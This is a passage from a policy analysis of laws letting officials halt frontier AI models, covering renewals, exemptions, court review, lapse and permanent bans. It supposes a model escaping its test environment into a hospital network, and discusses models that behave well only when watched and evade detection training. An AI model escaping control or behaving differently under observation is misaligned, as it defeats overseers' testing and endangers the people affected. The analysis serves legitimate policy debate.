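Requiring new evidence for each renewal could end a halt simply because the halt had stopped the training that would have produced that evidence. A drafter could instead let officials renew the order by proving that they had done the research open to them, such as tests on smaller models. But a renewal would then show more about how diligent officials had been than about whether training was still dangerous.

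### Exempt projects

Whether an exemption makes sense depends on the danger. If officials fear that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals, they can reasonably let vetted military staff keep using it. If they fear that the model will escape its operators' control, a copy on a Pentagon server poses much the same risk as one on the company's server. The July FRONTIER Act excluded "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk without drawing this distinction.

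The best argument for a military exemption is that the armed forces may need the halted model to defend against foreign ones. Officials could meet part of that need by allowing defensive testing under the same safeguards they demand of the developer. An exemption without safeguards would also be harder to defend in court, because a judge would want to know why the government was running a system it had called uncontrollable.

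Exemptions for small developers spare firms that can't afford lawyers and probably can't build anything very dangerous, but it's hard to define which developers are small. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* reports that the Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A laboratory with rich investors and no sales could therefore be exempt. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power had no minimum revenue.

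Its computing threshold has a different flaw. The July bill let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though a dangerous model will need less computing each year if training methods keep improving. The Canary Institute wants officials to be able to lower the threshold instead.

### When review begins

A judge can decide on the first day whether a statute covers an order, because that question doesn't depend on test results. Assessing the evidence for the order takes longer. If a court rules on that evidence in the first week, the judge will probably defer to the government with little evidence to review, and the government will then cite that ruling for months.

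It would make sense to review the government's legal authority and its evidence on separate schedules. The developer could challenge the government's authority immediately, and the government would have to file its evidence by the first renewal, with a hearing soon after. Officials would object to litigating during a crisis, but they would have had a month to prepare.

The July FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., with appeals going to the D.C. Circuit. This would prevent conflicting rulings like those on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. It would also give the D.C. Circuit, which sided with the Pentagon, the final decision unless the Supreme Court took the case.

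### What happens on lapse

The simplest rule is that all restrictions end when the halt expires, which gives the government a strong reason to prepare its case in time. But if a company then publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and no later order will get them back. Officials could still stop a company from offering a model through its own servers a week after access resumed. A statute could therefore let hosted access resume when the halt expires and hold back the publication of weights a little longer.

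Congress also has to stop officials from reissuing the same order as soon as it expires, as Michigan's governor in effect did with her emergency declaration. A fair rule would allow a new order only on facts that officials didn't have before.

Officials could also let an order lapse and then use a different law. The July FRONTIER Act addressed this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, apparently including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute worries that this leaves Commerce, which has little experience of such crises, in charge while the FBI, the Pentagon and the civilian cyber-defence agency work out who does what. That concern about coordination is fair, but without some such rule the expiry date would do little to constrain officials. Even with the rule, an official could restrict a model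 on another ground, such as espionage.

### Twelve months under one order

Suppose a statute lets the Secretary halt an AI model for 30 days and renew the order twice, for 60 days each time, after which only Congress can extend it. A model then breaks out of its test environment and gets into a hospital's network. The Secretary orders the developer to stop offering it but lets outside testers keep examining it.

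| Day | What happens | What a court would ask | Record the government would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary halts the model | Does the statute cover this? Was there time to hear the developer first? | A written finding, logs of the break-in, and conditions for ending the halt |
| 30 | First renewal | What have officials tested? Would a narrower order do? | Test results, the developer's reply, and an answer to it |
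| 90 | Second renewal | Has the developer repaired the fault? Why may others run similar models? | Tests of the repaired version and a comparison with rival and exempt models |
| 150 | Congress extends the halt to day 365 | Does the extension violate the Constitution? | Hearings, findings in the statute, and a fixed end date |
| 365 | The halt ends unless Congress votes again | If it votes again, do the facts still support the law? | A report on the year's tests and a plan for bringing the model back |

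The developer would probably lose on day 0, when the break-in is recent and nobody has a better explanation. Its best chance of winning is between days 90 and 150, if it has a repaired version that passes the tests. Once Congress votes to extend the halt, the government's legal position improves sharply, even though the halt is older by then. If Congress refuses, the order lapses, and a court would be right to treat a new order based on the same facts as an evasion.

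The better a test is, the more a pass should count. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the repaired model would still attack other systems. They run a test that detects such a model 80 percent of the time and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 17 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.6).

A model that behaves well only when watched would weaken the test. The Canary Institute warns that training a model against the misbehaviour its developers detect mostly selects for misbehaviour that is harder to detect. If the test exposes only 30 percent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 50 percent to 41 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). The government and the developer could agree on the result and still argue for months about what it proves, so the statute should say how much remaining risk justifies a renewal.

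### Objections to an expiry date

A developer can wait out a halt that will probably end in 30 days, since keeping the staff on the payroll and resuming on day 31 may be cheaper than rebuilding the model. It could even withhold data so that the Secretary has no evidence to support a renewal. One remedy is to pause the 30-day limit while a developer refuses to give testers access, provided that a judge, not the Secretary, decides whether it has refused. The prospect of renewal also discourages waiting, but only if developers think renewal is likely.

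Chips and training methods also improve in the meantime. If a dollar bought twice as much useful training each year, a run that would have cost $1 billion at the start of a one-year halt would cost $500 million at the end. The same budget could then train a much more capable system, and more companies could afford the original one. In the pandemic, delay mostly reduced the danger, because each month brought a vaccine closer. A halt on AI also gives safety research time to progress, but nobody can promise that it will outpace the improvements in chips and training methods.

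The power may also expire at a bad time, just as Kentucky's limit on emergency orders took effect in the middle of the Delta surge. Congress could be in recess or fighting over a budget in the week that testers find something alarming.

A standing statute with expiring orders partly solves the problem of an order lapsing at a bad time, because officials can issue another if new evidence justifies it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) uses the June episode to argue for a permanent framework, since officials improvised with laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. But a standing power doesn't help when the old evidence was good and the order lapsed only because Congress failed to act.

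The statute itself doesn't obviously need an end date either. A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had one for a different provision. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. That kind of end date makes Congress revisit a bargain with the states. An end date on the halt power would remove the government's only clear authority to order a halt, and nobody has a good way to choose that date in advance.

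Limits that continue after the halt would deal better with improving technology. When the halt lapsed, the developer could reopen the model to vetted customers but would have to wait before training anything larger. The SAFE AI Act's bounds on growth could work this way because they don't depend on an emergency order. But officials might never lift the limits, so the limits need their own statutory basis and end date. Otherwise, the halt becomes a licensing system that Congress never voted for. Sixty or ninety days would be long enough to avoid a sudden return to normal development and short enough for a court to accept as a transition.

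To deal with delay in Congress, the statute can fast-track an extension by sending it straight to the floor, limiting debate and requiring a vote by a set day. Congress already uses procedures like this for trade agreements, and a similar one produced the 2019 votes on the border emergency. They guarantee a vote but not a majority, and either house can change its own rules. Still, a lapse is much easier to defend when the people entitled to decide have rejected an extension on a recorded vote than when nobody scheduled one. The statute could add a few days' grace if Congress is away.

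### The case for a permanent ban

All these devices are based on the assumption that a halt should end unless someone shows why it should continue. Supporters of the Sanders bill have a good reason to reject that assumption for superintelligence. An end date makes sense if the danger will fade or if people will soon know enough to handle it. But if a system far more capable than humans would be disastrous whenever somebody built it, an end date would only delay the disaster, and better chips would make it worse.

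A permanent ban also changes what companies do, because investors who expect it to last will put their money elsewhere. If they expected it to end in a year, they would keep a laboratory ready. A later Congress can still repeal a permanent ban, but the people who want to build the system then have to win the vote, which seems fair if they are the ones creating the risk.

Leaving out the end date would make the bill only slightly harder to defend in court. Courts would probably apply rational basis review to a congressional ban on building a type of product with or without an end date, unless a judge treated the ban as a restriction on speech.

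The stronger objection, made in Reason, is that the bill's list of "precursor" traits would criminalize AI that people already use. An overbroad temporary order expires in a few weeks, but fixing an overbroad permanent ban takes a new law, which one house or the president could block. Congress could reduce that risk by permanently banning only a narrow class of systems and reviewing the list of precursors every year or two. Even then it would need a separate emergency power, because a ban on superintelligence wouldn't apply to a less capable model that had just hacked a hospital.
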